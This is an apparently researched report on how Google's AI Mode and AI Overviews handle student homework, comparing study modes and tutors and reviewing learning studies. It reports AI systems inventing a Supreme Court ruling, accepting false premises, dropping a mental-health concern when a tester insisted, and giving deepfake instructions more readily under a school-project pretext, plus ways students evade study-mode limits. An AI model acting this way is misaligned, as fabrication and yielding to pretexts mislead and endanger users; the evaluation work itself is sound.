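Even an adequate answer could lack depth. Most answers about Rosalind Franklin correctly named her X-ray work and Photo 51, her famous image of DNA. Only one explained that systemic barriers, and not just her circumstances, kept her from getting credit. The others would earn a student good marks on a question about what Franklin contributed, but much lower marks on why she went unrecognized.

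Google's AI Search also gave materially different answers to 43% of repeated queries. When testers asked who created the first accurate world map, one AI Overview focused on European mapmakers and another included a wider range of people and perspectives.

It's unclear whether the 43% applies to AI Mode, the feature that did the homework. The assessment doesn't say which feature the figure covers, but Fowler attributes it to AI Overviews alone, and the published example shows two AI Overviews. AI Mode could be more consistent or less consistent than that.

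The Institute tested current events separately, with these approximate results:

| Type of question | AI Mode | AI Overviews |
|---|---|---|
| Facts with a known answer, such as who holds an office | 90–100% accurate | 85–90% accurate |
| News from the days before the test | 75% fully accurate | 75% fully accurate |
| Questions built on a false premise | 80% rejected | 50% rejected |

In the false-premise questions, testers asked, for example, how the Senate had voted "yesterday" on a bill it hadn't voted on. AI Mode usually pointed out the false premise. AI Overviews often accepted it, and in one case described a unanimous Supreme Court ruling that didn't exist, including a defendant. Both features wrongly treated a continuing federal case against TikTok as finished.

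None of these percentages is a homework grade. The history scorers looked for expected content and warning signs, while a teacher grading an essay also considers its argument and organization. AI Mode failed a fifth of the traps, but homework rarely asks about events that never happened, so this doesn't mean it gets a fifth of homework wrong. The weakness matters more when the student's own request contains a mistake, such as asking how a law changed schools when Congress never passed that law.

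### Facts and their sources

Common Sense Media also audited more than 2,100 of the links in the answers. It found that 29% led to user-generated material, such as Facebook posts, Reddit threads and YouTube clips, and about 30% led to high-quality sources, such as government agencies and peer-reviewed research. These figures don't measure how well the answers would score as homework either. The links don't matter for a sheet of equations, and weak sources count against an essay only if the teacher grades the sources.

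Ordinary search results also send students to these sites, so the 29% should be compared with the share in those results. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, collected 7,583 AI Overviews in March and April 2026. User-generated platforms supplied 14.2% of the links in the overviews, but 49.9% of the links in the ordinary results on the same pages. The searches came from Google's list of trending queries, about half of them on sports, which may be why the 14.2% is so far below the Institute's figure. The top three ordinary results scored slightly higher for credibility than the overviews' sources, so a student who opened only those three would do about as well as one who relied on the overview's sources.

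Xu and colleagues then split the overviews into 98,020 claims and used a language model to compare each one with the pages its overview cited. They found that 11% of the claims lacked support. For 4.1% of the claims, a cited page contradicted the claim or the pages disagreed with each other, and for 7%, no page that the researchers could read mentioned it. Unsupported claims can still be true, and some of the 7% may have come from social media posts, which the researchers didn't collect.

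The startup Oumi tested the accuracy of AI Overviews for The New York Times by running 4,326 searches from SimpleQA, a standard set of factual questions. AI Overviews got 85% right in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026, after Google moved to its Gemini 3 model, according to The Star's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026), a reprint of the Times article. Google objected that the question set contains errors and doesn't reflect what people search for. Oumi also used AI to check the answers, and the checker can make mistakes.

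As the answers improved, the share of correct answers linking to pages that didn't fully support them rose from 37% in October to 56% by February.

A student who copied the AI Overviews for a worksheet of ten questions like Oumi's would get about nine right. AI Mode might do slightly better, since it beat AI Overviews on two of the Institute's three kinds of current-events question, but neither outside study tested AI Mode.

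### Math

Warnings about chatbots and math go out of date quickly. *AI Mode Is Not Good At Math* (Caulfield, 2025) offered teachers a video example to show students. Caulfield attributed this weakness to cost, because the fast, free AI Mode of October 2025 didn't do the expensive reasoning that had made paid chatbots good at math. Euronews (2025) reported that researchers gave five chatbots, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, 500 everyday calculations that same month, and none scored above 63%.

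Google has since changed AI Mode's default model at least twice. It switched to Gemini 3.5 Flash in May 2026, according to Google's *A new era for AI Search*, so that model presumably did the 180 assignments. It made Gemini 4 Hydrogen the default on November 12, according to *Google Makes Gemini 4 Hydrogen The Default Model In AI Mode* (Southern, 2026). So even the Institute's results describe an earlier version of AI Mode than the one students now use.

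A test of slightly older Gemini models gives the best idea of how Gemini handles school math. *LiveK12Bench* (Wang, Yin et al., 2026) uses questions from 200 Chinese high school exam papers published in 2026, too recent for the models to have seen in training. Gemini 3 Flash answered 87.2% of the math questions correctly, and the larger Gemini 3 Pro answered 88.3%. Those are good marks, and the exams are much harder than a seventh grader's geometry sheet.

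The models did worse when they had to read the exam from a picture, as AI Mode does when a student photographs a worksheet. Wang and colleagues chose 200 questions with awkward layouts, such as a diagram far from its question, and gave the models images of whole pages. Gemini 3 Flash scored 55% and Gemini 3 Pro scored 60%. The paper reports a drop of around 30 points, but its starting figures match the scores for the full set of math questions. The picture test used selected questions from four subjects, so some of the drop may come from harder questions.

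Wang and colleagues also graded the reasoning. On questions that a model could get right by luck, Gemini 3 Flash scored 91.6 out of 100 for its answers but only 75.4 for the steps behind them. A student copying a table of answers wouldn't notice the weaker reasoning, but a teacher who asks for the working might.

Suppose a model gets each problem right 87% of the time and its errors are independent. On a ten-problem sheet, it would average almost nine correct answers, and about one sheet in four would be perfect. If the problems were easier and its success rate were 98%, about four sheets in five would be perfect. Either result would look normal for a good student.

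The strongest models are far beyond school math. The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100pc at top maths contest* reports that in July 2026, two Chinese companies' models scored 100% on the questions from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for high school students. But models still make mistakes on easy tasks. In November, Google DeepMind released a test of 544 elementary prompts, including counting objects and reading signs, to see whether models get them right every time. The best score was 92.4%, by OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Faisal (2026), *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*. No Google model came first, according to Rojas (2026), *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*. Such mistakes could matter for homework, because a model that misreads a 6 as an 8 will solve the wrong problem,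 even if its math is correct.

### Essays

Nobody appears to have published marks from teachers who graded AI Mode's essays without knowing where they came from. The nearest recent evidence is from Estonia's national school-leaving exam. In *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026), AI-written essays scored at least as well as students' essays.

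The study warns against treating these scores as a contest between students and machines. It attributes them to grading rubrics that describe qualities a language model can reliably produce. For example, a chatbot can easily earn points for a clear thesis, tidy paragraphs and correct grammar. The grading was also machine-assisted, and software might score machine-written prose higher than a teacher would.

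Unlike most exam graders, a classroom teacher also knows how the student normally writes, so an essay that impresses a grader could get a lower mark, or an awkward question, at school.

A fair test wouldn't be difficult to design. For *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), researchers recruited 309 graders with master's or doctoral degrees to score student essays from 0 to 10. Three or four people graded each essay without knowing who had written it or whether the student had been given access to AI. Those essays were students' own writing, but the Institute could mix its 90 AI Mode essays with essays by real 11- and 15-year-olds and have teachers grade them in the same way.

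### What a teacher would notice

Teachers can often catch copying by comparing students' work. If four students make the same strange claim about the Crusades, they probably got it from the same source. AI answers that change from one search to the next weaken this check. Four students who ask the same question may get different examples and emphases, which will make their essays look independently written. The teacher can't solve this by running the question through Google first, because the teacher may get a different answer again.

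Four math sheets with the same mistakes would be evidence of copying, but four perfect sheets are not, because correct answers match no matter who found them. If AI Mode makes different mistakes each time, teachers will see fewer shared mistakes, but the Institute didn't report how much AI Mode's math answers varied.

Invented details, such as a Supreme Court ruling that the court never made, are easier to catch. Few of the links are likely to be fake. They are more likely to lead to real pages that don't support the sentence, and finding those takes time. The answers that the Institute audited averaged 7.71 citations, so a class of 25 could hand in more than 190 links. Students who write their own essays also misread sources, so a bad citation is a reason to ask the student about it, not proof of copying.

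A teacher could also try to catch students who use AI Mode by putting a false premise in the essay question. Going by the Institute's results, AI Mode would detect the false premise about four times in five and probably flag it to the student, so this method would be more likely to catch honest students who trusted their teacher.

### More accurate answers

Better accuracy makes copying more tempting, but it also helps students who are only checking their work. If a student has correctly written 36 and AI Mode gives 38, the student may well cross out the right answer. Students who are stuck are even more likely to be misled, because someone who can't solve a problem usually can't tell that the solution is wrong.

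Errors are one of the few reasons a student who only wants to finish would hesitate to use an AI answer. Amanda Kordeliski, president of the American Association of School Librarians, told K-12 Dive that students get "a little wary" after something "wildly inaccurate" from an AI Overview ends up in their presentation or project. When Kordeliski searched for information about iron deficiency, the AI Overview included advice to carry rocks in your pocket.

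Stein (2026), in *Google Search gets a major upgrade with Gemini 4 Hydrogen*, promised "more helpful, visual, and intuitive responses". If the new model also makes fewer mistakes, students who check their work will have less reason to doubt a correct answer, but those who copy will get better grades and have fewer embarrassing errors to discourage them from copying.

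## How do study modes and AI tutors respond to the same request?

Nobody appears to have published a test that gave the same assignments to AI Mode and to a study mode, a chatbot setting meant to guide students with questions and hints. Any comparison has to rely on separate tests, which used different assignments and wording and were sometimes a year apart. The Institute came closest in 2026, when it tested Gemini for schools, AI Mode and ChatGPT. But it hasn't published the 180 assignments it gave AI Mode, so outsiders can't tell whether the other two chatbots received them too.

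The separate tests suggest that study modes differ from AI Mode mainly in how they start a conversation. A study mode often opens with a question, while AI Mode opened with the answers. But a student who wants finished work can still get it from at least two products with study modes, Gemini and ChatGPT.

### How a study mode works

A study mode can run on the same language model as the ordinary chatbot. The company adds system instructions, text that the model receives before the student's message, telling it to act as a tutor. These might tell the model to find out what the student already knows, ask one question at a time, give a hint when the student is stuck and check understanding before moving on.

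When ChatGPT's Study mode launched in July 2025, it relied on instructions given to the model. OpenAI explained in *Introducing study mode* that this approach let it learn quickly from students' feedback, despite causing "some inconsistent behavior and mistakes across conversations". The company planned to train the behavior into its main models later.

Study modes and AI tutors will probably be somewhat inconsistent, because the model can still solve the problem and its training favors doing what users ask. When a student types "just tell me", the request conflicts with the company's instructions, and the model may follow either.

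Google also trained a version of Gemini for teaching, called LearnLM, which it introduced in 2024 and later built into its main Gemini models. The training used example conversations with explicit teaching instructions, such as not revealing the answer, so that the model would get better at following such instructions rather than learn one fixed teaching style. Somebody still has to supply the instructions. AI Mode presumably has no instructions to teach, which may be why it can run on a Gemini model and still return a page of answers.

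Students can supply such instructions themselves. *Can AI be a Teaching Partner?* (2026) tested ChatGPT, Gemini and the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek with an opening prompt that told them to act as teachers, and Gemini gave the fewest immediate solutions. In one programming exercise, ChatGPT explained the key concepts and gave an example, while Gemini gave an example and then asked the user to come up with one. AI Mode might do the same for a seventh grader who asked for a quiz instead of the answers. The Institute's testers asked for finished work, so their results don't show whether it would.

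The products differ in who starts the tutoring and how a student can get out of it:

| Product | What starts the tutoring | How a student can avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| AI Mode, as tested in summer 2026 | Nothing, unless the student asks for it | No need to |
| Guided Learning in Gemini | The student selects it or follows a teacher's link | Switch back to ordinary Gemini |
| Study mode in ChatGPT for Teens | The student selects it, a reminder suggests it, or it starts at set hours | Choose "Show me the answer" or leave the mode |
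| Claude's Learning mode | The student selects it | Switch back to ordinary Claude |
| Khanmigo | It is the product's normal behavior | Open a different chatbot |

Khanmigo is an AI tutor rather than a study mode, because students can't simply switch its limits off.

### One equation answered both ways

This made-up example shows how the two styles differ. A student uploads the equation 3(*x* − 4) = 2*x* + 5 and asks for *x*.

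A reply in AI Mode's style contains the whole solution:

3*x* − 12 = 2*x* + 5, so *x* = 17

It might end with an offer to explain the steps. The student writes down 17 and goes on to the next problem.

A reply in a study mode's style leaves out the 17 and prompts the student to multiply out the parentheses on the left side. Suppose the student answers 3*x* − 4, having multiplied only the first term by 3. The study mode could correct this, but a better hint would let the student find the mistake, perhaps by trying *x* = 5 in both expressions. The original gives 3 × 1 = 3, while the student's version gives 15 − 4 = 11, so the two aren't equivalent.

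The student changes the left side to 3*x* − 12. The study mode then asks how to get all the *x* terms on one side, and the student gets *x* = 17. Finally, it asks the student to put 17 back into the equation, where both sides come to 39.

The original mistake would have led the student to *x* = 9. AI Mode's answer would have shown that 9 was wrong, but the student would still have had to find out why. The study mode's first question revealed the misunderstanding.

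It also needed four replies where AI Mode needed one. At that rate, a sheet of ten problems would take forty replies, though a student who was learning should need fewer hints toward the end. A tired student is likely to ask for the answers partway through.

### Guided Learning in Gemini

Google added Guided Learning to the Gemini app in August 2025. At the launch, *Guided Learning in Gemini* (Heymans, 2025) showed the same physics homework problem answered with and without the feature. Ordinary Gemini gave the information immediately, while Guided Learning began by breaking the problem into steps. The comparison is direct, but Google chose the problem, and the ordinary answer came from the Gemini app rather than AI Mode.

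Guided Learning grew out of Learning Coach, one of Gemini's "Gems", which are versions of the chatbot with custom instructions. According to Google's *How Gemini's Guided Learning can help you study more effectively*, people wanted help with understanding, "not just answers", without having to write elaborate prompts.

The Institute examined Guided Learning in January 2026 for *Gemini K–12* (2026), Common Sense Media's assessment of the Gemini version for school accounts. It called the mode "a thoughtful design choice" and found that teaching through questions could help students work through problems and understand concepts more deeply. But students had to choose the mode and make a real effort, and they could switch back to ordinary Gemini at any time, so it worked only for those "who already want to engage".

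Guided Learning itself would write essays, solve problem sets and fill in uploaded worksheets, so students didn't have to switch out of it to get their homework done. This is a more serious weakness than how easily students can leave the mode, because a school that kept them in it would still have a chatbot that did their homework. The Institute also found it hard to draw the line between helping and doing the work. A student who asks for help with the introduction, then with each paragraph, may end up with a complete essay without ever asking for one.

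The finding shows that Guided Learning can complete homework, but it isn't a success rate comparable to AI Mode's 180 out of 180.

It can also be reconciled with Torney's remark to Klein that other Gemini apps sometimes push back with lines such as "Let's do it together". An app that sometimes pushes back could still complete many essays, and Torney may have been thinking of a different version, since the Institute had also tested Gemini for teenagers and for children under 13.

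Gemini might also object at first and then do the work if the student asks again. The January assessment describes this pattern in conversations about mental health, where Gemini raised an appropriate concern but dropped it when the tester insisted nothing was wrong. The Institute doesn't report the same pattern for homework, but a student who is told "let's do it together" has an obvious reason to repeat the request.

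Google's AI Mode and Gemini appear to differ only slightly. AI Mode never objected to completing the assignment, while Gemini sometimes objected but could still end up finishing it.

The January assessment also found that Gemini's replies averaged an 11th-grade reading level, and that a sixth grader got the same responses as a high school senior. This is a bigger problem for tutoring than for copying, because a sixth grader can copy an answer without understanding it but has to understand a hint to use it.

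Teachers can write their own Gem, for example with instructions never to state a final answer, but no setting makes students use it, and ordinary Gemini remains available. Google also gives teachers a link to Guided Learning to post for a class. McKay, in *Google Launches Guided Learning for Gemini, Joining the AI Tutor Arms Race*, called this "more suggestion than solution" because teachers couldn't require the mode or stop students from leaving it. The web version of Common Sense Media's January assessment, *Gemini K-12*, recommends that Google add ways to ensure students engage with Guided Learning instead of using it to complete assignments.

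### ChatGPT's Study mode

OpenAI has gone further than Google in steering teenagers toward its study mode. On August 18, 2026, it launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of features and restrictions for users aged 13 to 17. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, the company automatically places users in it if they give an age in that range or if its system estimates that they are under 18.

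Study mode is still optional for most conversations, but two new features promote it. Study Hours let a teenager or a linked parent choose times when new chats start in Study mode. Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT for Teens*, described the aim as pushing teenagers "towards studying rather than collecting answers". The other feature, a homework reminder, is supposed to detect when a teenager tries to take a shortcut on an assignment.

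The Institute had already tested ChatGPT in July and early August. After the launch, it repeated the same prompts on the same kinds of accounts, so it could see what the new features had changed. Common Sense Media published the results in October in its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, which gave ChatGPT the same "unacceptable risk" rating as Google Search. Both ratings cover much more than homework.

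The study features were easy to avoid. A new "Show me the answer" option let teenagers skip the tutoring. During Study Hours set by a parent, teenagers could leave Study mode by deleting the "@study" prefix from their message. The parent might reasonably but mistakenly believe that ChatGPT wouldn't do homework during those hours.

In *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, Fowler (2026) says more bluntly that the teen version "does kids' homework for them". Fowler works for the Institute, so this isn't independent confirmation. OpenAI disputed the assessment and said the testing didn't reflect how its teen safeguards work, according to Bot Mutiny's *Common Sense Rates ChatGPT for Teens an Unacceptable Risk* (2026), which relays a TechCrunch report. That coverage is mostly about teenagers in crisis, and it is unclear whether OpenAI's objection extends to homework.

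A "Show me the answer" option has some merit, because a student who is still lost after three hints may learn more from a worked solution than from a fourth hint. But a student can also use it before trying anything. OpenAI could show the option only after a serious attempt, though the model would then have to assess which attempts are serious.

People who used the new version without trying to break it had a better experience. For Weldon's *A Principal and a Student Reviewed the New ChatGPT for Teens*, Laura Yeager, an Oklahoma elementary school principal, asked ChatGPT for a study guide to *Of Mice and Men*. Instead of writing one, it prompted her to think about the relationships among the characters and the meaning of certain events, and she approved. But many students could properly ask for a study guide, so the example also shows that a study mode can withhold help that isn't cheating.

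Annie, an 11th grader in Alabama, used Study mode for Spanish. It started with basic verb forms to gauge Annie's level before moving to harder material and practice problems. In longer conversations, though, it sometimes stopped teaching the way Annie had asked. A tutor that depends on instructions could have the same trouble with a long problem set, where it must keep withholding answers for dozens of messages.

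### Claude and Khanmigo

Anthropic introduced Claude's Learning mode in April 2025, at first for universities, and later offered it to other users. Like the other study modes, it asks questions instead of answering directly. Its original audience was older than the children whose accounts the Institute used to test AI Mode, so it is less relevant to a seventh grader's worksheet than Gemini or ChatGPT. A journalist gave Claude and ChatGPT seven prompts at about high school level for Tom's Guide's *I tested ChatGPT-5 Study mode vs Claude Learning mode with 7 prompts* and found their modes "very different". Seven prompts are too few to show how reliably either mode withholds an answer.

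Khan Academy, a nonprofit known for its free online lessons, launched Khanmigo in 2023 using a model from OpenAI. It designed the tutor to lead students toward an answer without supplying it. Students can open Khanmigo while working on a Khan Academy exercise, for which Khan Academy already has the correct solution and hints. This gives Khanmigo an advantage over a general chatbot, because it doesn't have to solve the problem before judging the student's attempt.

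Khanmigo also has no ordinary mode that will write the essay, so its limits are firmer than those of a study mode. They may not always hold, because Khanmigo uses a language model that could solve the equation, and a persistent student might get the answer out of it. The Institute's assessments of Gemini, Google Search and ChatGPT don't cover Khanmigo, so they don't show how often that happens.

### Do study modes give the answer away?

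There is little independent evidence on how study modes and AI tutors respond to the same request. The most direct comparison is in *TeachLM* (2025), a paper on training language models with data from real lessons. The researchers tested ChatGPT's Study mode, Google's Guided Learning and Claude's Learning mode by hand, on subjects including simple quadratic equations, Latin and black holes. They found that ChatGPT "appears to still give away answers with minimal prompting".

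Gemini and Claude had a different weakness. When a student was confused, they repeatedly rephrased or re-explained the problem and made little effort to find out why. In the equation example, this would mean restating the rule for parentheses several times without identifying the student's mistake, which was multiplying only the first term.

None of the three spent much time finding out what the student already knew or wanted to learn. Gemini and ChatGPT also tended to end each reply with exactly one question, and the researchers suspected this was simply a result of the chatbots' instructions. Annie's later experience with Spanish was better in this respect, but hers is a single account from a student who chose to study.

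The researchers said they compared the three modes to get "a directional sense" of them, and they reported impressions rather than rates. They were also promoting their own approach to building a teaching model, which gave them some reason to look for faults in the alternatives. The test is more than a year old, and all three companies have released new models since then.

Counting refusals would be a poor way to rank tutors, because a chatbot could get a perfect score by repeating the same useless question and never revealing the answer. A student stuck with that tutor would soon go back to AI Mode.

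Unlike a chatbot that only supplies answers, a good tutor also has to notice the student's mistakes. If it misses one, its next question can send the student further in the wrong direction. *Share your Screen and Talk to Gemini* (2026) analyzed 1,170 replies from an AI tutor to children who shared their screens and talked to it while working in Scratch, a programming language made of colored blocks. The tutor missed errors in 22 of 23 sessions. Following a child's work on a live screen is presumably harder than checking a typed equation, so the result may not carry over to algebra homework.

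*Towards AI Agents for Course Instruction in Higher Education* (2025) reported that, as of October 2025, nobody had systematically evaluated study modes in live classrooms. Trials of what students learn from AI tutors address a different question from how often those tutors provide answers on request.

A direct comparison could count the requests needed to get finished work from each product. If a product didn't finish an assignment at the first request, testers would ask again in fixed wording, up to perhaps five times.

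The number of requests it takes before a study mode gives in would be more informative than a single completion rate. If the testers kept asking, a study mode that gave in after five requests would count as a failure on the Institute's 180-assignment measure, just like one that gave in immediately. The difference could matter a great deal for a student who is only mildly tempted to copy.

### Should Search redirect homework to a tutor?

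The proposal from Common Sense Media that Google steer student accounts toward learning support would bring some of this behavior into Search.

AI Mode should be able to recognize homework in simple cases. It already reads the worksheet to solve it, and a page headed "Name" and "Date" with ten numbered equations is probably homework.

OpenAI's homework reminders are the closest precedent. *ChatGPT for Teens* says they can recognize when a student seems to be taking a shortcut and redirect the student toward Study mode. The company's help center, as the Institute quotes it, says only that the reminders "may suggest Study mode". The Institute is asking Google for much more than a suggestion that a student can dismiss.

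On launch day, before the Institute had tested the reminders, Torney and Radesky asked how easily a student could get around them in the same chat, in another mode or by logging out (*What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*). The same questions apply to the Institute's own proposal for Search.

A redirect that depends on a student account doesn't work for students who are signed out, as is common on library computers and shared family devices. It could also miss students whose schools have turned off the Search and Assistant service, because Search then treats them much like signed-out users. Those schools may be among the ones most concerned about AI. Google could redirect every signed-out user who uploads a worksheet, but that would also redirect adults.

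False ages cause a similar problem. OpenAI estimates users' ages instead of verifying them, using clues such as the kinds of questions they ask, according to ABC News' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens, promising a more age-appropriate chatbot* (2026). In the Institute's tests, ChatGPT accounts registered to adults never switched to the teen version, even after testers told the chatbot they were 13. A child who claimed to be an adult on a Google account could avoid the redirect the same way.

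A student may also get answers instead of tutoring by typing in the equations separately, because a single equation contains less evidence that it is homework. Suppose a detector recognizes 95% of full worksheets as homework but only 20% of single equations (these percentages are invented). A student who uploads a ten-problem worksheet will almost certainly get tutoring, while one who types in the ten equations separately will get about eight answers.

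AI Mode could do better by considering the whole session, since ten similar equations in a row look a lot like a worksheet. It can already combine clues this way. When a tester who had been searching for extreme weight loss asked about a red mark on their knuckles, AI Mode connected the mark to the earlier searches and identified it as a sign of purging. But AI Overviews treat every search as new, so a student could avoid detection by typing each equation into the ordinary search box.

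Typing problems one by one is slower than taking a photo. The extra work might lead some students to try a page of long word problems themselves, but it probably wouldn't with ten short equations.

Limiting the redirect to student accounts would spare most parents and teachers who have a good reason to want the answer. If age is only estimated, mistakes can still cause trouble for adults. According to Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens*, adults whom OpenAI wrongly places in the teen version must verify their age through an outside company to get out. Google could avoid much of this by relying on ages it already has, but it would miss children who lied about theirs.

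Students who want to check finished work are a harder case. If 30 of every 100 uploads came from students who had already solved the problems on another sheet, even a perfect homework detector would redirect all 30. Search could help them by asking for their answers and pointing out which ones were wrong, without revealing the right ones. A student who only wanted to copy could enter random numbers but would gain little.

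Students might also lie about why they need the answers, for instance by posing as a teacher making an answer key. In the Institute's tests, both features gave deepfake instructions more consistently when testers said they were doing a school project, which suggests that a stated purpose can affect Google's AI. A homework redirect would have to give more weight to the age listed on the account than to the student's explanation.

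Yeager, the Oklahoma principal, expects teenagers who want shortcuts to find them because "there are many AI programs out there". That is surely true of determined students, but others may start with a search and decide to copy only when a full set of answers appears. Responding with a question instead could keep them from copying. The case for redirecting students this way depends heavily on how large this second group is, which nobody seems to know.

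China offers a precedent for restricting several chatbots at once. During the national university entrance exam in June 2025, chatbots including ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen reportedly stopped answering questions about photographed test papers. This made it harder for a student refused by one chatbot to use another. The companies disabled the feature for everyone, so they didn't have to work out who was taking the exam.

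That was tolerable because the exam lasts only a few days. Homework lasts most of the year, and adults would not put up with losing photo search every school night. The Chinese companies were also protecting an exam in which students can't use any outside help, but students may be allowed to get help with homework.

Google's plan to use Guided Learning in Search on school accounts is more practical. If it's on by default for every student with a school account, Google won't need to detect homework or guess anyone's age. But in January, Guided Learning in Gemini still filled in worksheets when students asked. Unless Google has fixed that, students could still get a completed worksheet from the new version of Search after a few more messages.

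## Does getting finished homework from AI harm learning?

Several studies support the view that students who hand in AI's work without doing any of their own probably learn less. The evidence on AI help in general is more mixed, because students who use a chatbot for hints or explanations often learn as much as they would have without it, and sometimes more. No published trial appears to have tested AI Mode, so the Institute's claim that it undermines learning depends on results from other chatbots, mostly with students older than 11.

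### The Institute's argument

Common Sense Media makes its case in one short paragraph, which comes down to three steps:

1. Children learn through productive struggle, which means working hard on a problem before they know the answer.
2. A finished answer removes the struggle.
3. AI Mode gives finished answers, so it undermines learning.

The paragraph cites no study for the first step, the claim that struggle is a primary way for children to develop working memory, reasoning, emotional self-regulation, confidence and resilience. It attributes this idea to "educational neuroscience." Good evidence supports a narrower claim, that effort during practice improves what students can later remember and do. The main trials of AI and learning measured test scores and occasionally persistence, so they can't show whether a chatbot affects a child's emotional self-regulation.

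The third step holds only for students who haven't already done the work themselves. The Institute didn't measure learning, and it says it didn't evaluate the long-term impacts of using Google Search.

### When effort helps and when it doesn't

The best-established research behind productive struggle is on retrieval practice, which means recalling something from memory instead of looking at it again. In a 2006 experiment, the psychologists Henry Roediger and Jeffrey Karpicke had college students read short passages, then either reread them or write down what they remembered. Five minutes later, the students who had reread the passages did slightly better. After a week, the rereaders recalled 42% of the material, while the students who had practiced recalling it remembered 56%.

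A worksheet gives the same kind of practice when a student has to remember how to find the area of a triangle. A student who copies the area from AI Mode skips that practice.

The psychologist Robert Bjork uses the term "desirable difficulties" for conditions that make practice harder but improve later performance. One example is mixing different types of problem on a worksheet, so students have to work out which method each one needs. Practice scores usually drop, so a good homework score can be a poor sign of how much a student has learned.

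In Manu Kapur's research on "productive failure," students try a problem that nobody has taught them to solve, usually fail, and then get a lesson on it. They often understand the idea better than students who had the lesson first. But the lesson is essential, so a child who is stuck on homework with nobody to explain it may fail without learning from it.

Beginners can also struggle too much. Research on worked examples, solutions written out step by step, has found that novices often learn more from studying them than from attempting the same problems. The usual explanation is that a beginner searching for a method has little attention left for understanding it. As students improve, the advantage shrinks and can reverse, so a good teacher moves them from examples to problems.

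AI can write useful worked examples. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, an experiment with 274 people, those who saw ChatGPT's help with math problems improved by 17%, while those who got no help improved by 1.85%. The help included worked solutions, so seeing an answer doesn't always prevent learning.

This complicates the second step of the Institute's argument. AI Mode's table of geometry answers has almost no value as a worked example, because it doesn't show the steps. But a student who accepted its offer of explanations, studied two solutions and did the other problems alone might well learn more than one who spent an hour stuck on the sheet.

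### The experiment at a Turkish high school

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) ran the most cited experiment on answer-giving AI in the fall of 2023. They gave students at a large Turkish high school access to GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, during math classes. PNAS published the study in 2025 as *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. The working-paper version was titled *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*.

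About fifty classes in grades 9 to 11 took part in four 90-minute sessions, which together covered about 15% of the semester's math. In each session, the teacher reviewed a topic, students worked through practice problems, and then they took an exam without notes, books or laptops. Each exam problem closely resembled one of the practice problems. The practice and the exam both counted toward students' grades.

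The researchers assigned whole classes at random to one of three groups, which differed only in the practice period:

- **No AI.** Students had their textbook and notes.
- **GPT Base.** Students also had a chatbot much like ChatGPT, with the current problem already loaded. Its instructions told it to tutor the student, but also to follow the student's instructions carefully.
- **GPT Tutor.** Students had the same chatbot with much stricter instructions. It was to ask for the student's work so far, give as little help as possible at first and never reveal the full solution. Teachers also supplied it with the correct solution and a list of common mistakes.

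The main analysis covered 839 students. The table gives scores out of 100. The score for students using each chatbot is the average for students without AI plus that chatbot's estimated effect.

| Group | Practice | Exam without AI |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT Base | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%. News stories tend to repeat the 17%, which is a relative figure. The estimated loss was 5.4 points on a hard exam, and the standard error implies a range of about 1 to 10 points.

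GPT Tutor raised students' practice scores by 127%, but on the exam they did about as well as classmates who had only a textbook. Its instructions avoided the harm but didn't produce a benefit. *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) rightly warns against citing this result as proof that AI tutoring improves learning.

Students with GPT Base didn't realize they had learned less, and those with GPT Tutor wrongly thought they had done significantly better on the exam. If this is typical, students who copy homework may not notice that they have learned less until they take a test, and perhaps not even then.

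### Copying or bad answers?

Bastani and colleagues think GPT Tutor avoided most of the harm because students couldn't use it as a "crutch". The most common message to GPT Base was "What is the answer?" Students with GPT Tutor sent more messages and spent 13% more time with it. Over the four sessions, they increasingly tried the problems themselves or asked for help with a particular step.

But GPT Tutor differed from GPT Base both in withholding answers and in having the correct ones. When the researchers asked GPT Base each of the 57 practice problems ten times, it answered correctly only 51% of the time. Perhaps students did badly on the exam because they had learned wrong methods from GPT Base. If so, the finding would have little bearing on AI Mode in 2026, which presumably gets most school math right.

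The researchers tested this by comparing problems on which GPT-4 often made mistakes with those on which it rarely did. Its logical errors lowered practice scores but had no clear effect on scores for the matching exam problems. Students also did about as badly in practice when GPT-4 made arithmetic errors as when its whole method was wrong, although arithmetic errors should have been easier to catch. Both patterns suggest that students copied the answers without reading the solutions.

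That is reasonable evidence for copying, but in the same analysis, the estimated exam loss for a problem on which GPT-4 made no errors is less certain, at 3.5 points plus or minus about 5. A chatbot that is nearly always right might do less harm than GPT-4 did in 2023, and this experiment can't rule out that it does no harm.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) describes a later experiment that avoided the problem of wrong answers by giving the AI assistant the correct solutions in advance. In it, 354 people worked through 15 fraction problems, and 191 of them, chosen at random, had the assistant and could get an answer by typing "answer?". When everyone then faced the same problems without AI, those who had used the assistant did worse and were more willing to skip problems.

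Of the results in these trials, the skipping relates most closely to the Institute's claim about resilience. Participants knew that wrong answers carried no penalty and that their pay didn't depend on their score, so skipping was a fair sign that they had lost patience. Students with a grade at stake might have kept going.

### Hints against answers

The most relevant comparison for a homework redirect in Search is between an AI that gives students answers and a version of the same AI that makes them do some of the work. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* lists six experiments that randomly steered students toward one kind of use or the other. It reports effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how spread out students' scores are. A gain of 0.26 SD would move a student from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile.

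In four of the six studies, steering students away from just taking answers raised their later test scores. The gain was 0.18 standard deviations (SD) in the Turkish experiment and 0.13 to 0.14 SD in one that required secondary school students to take notes. It was 0.78 SD in a study that gave undergraduates a structured series of prompts for reviewing construction engineering, but that study had only 95 participants.

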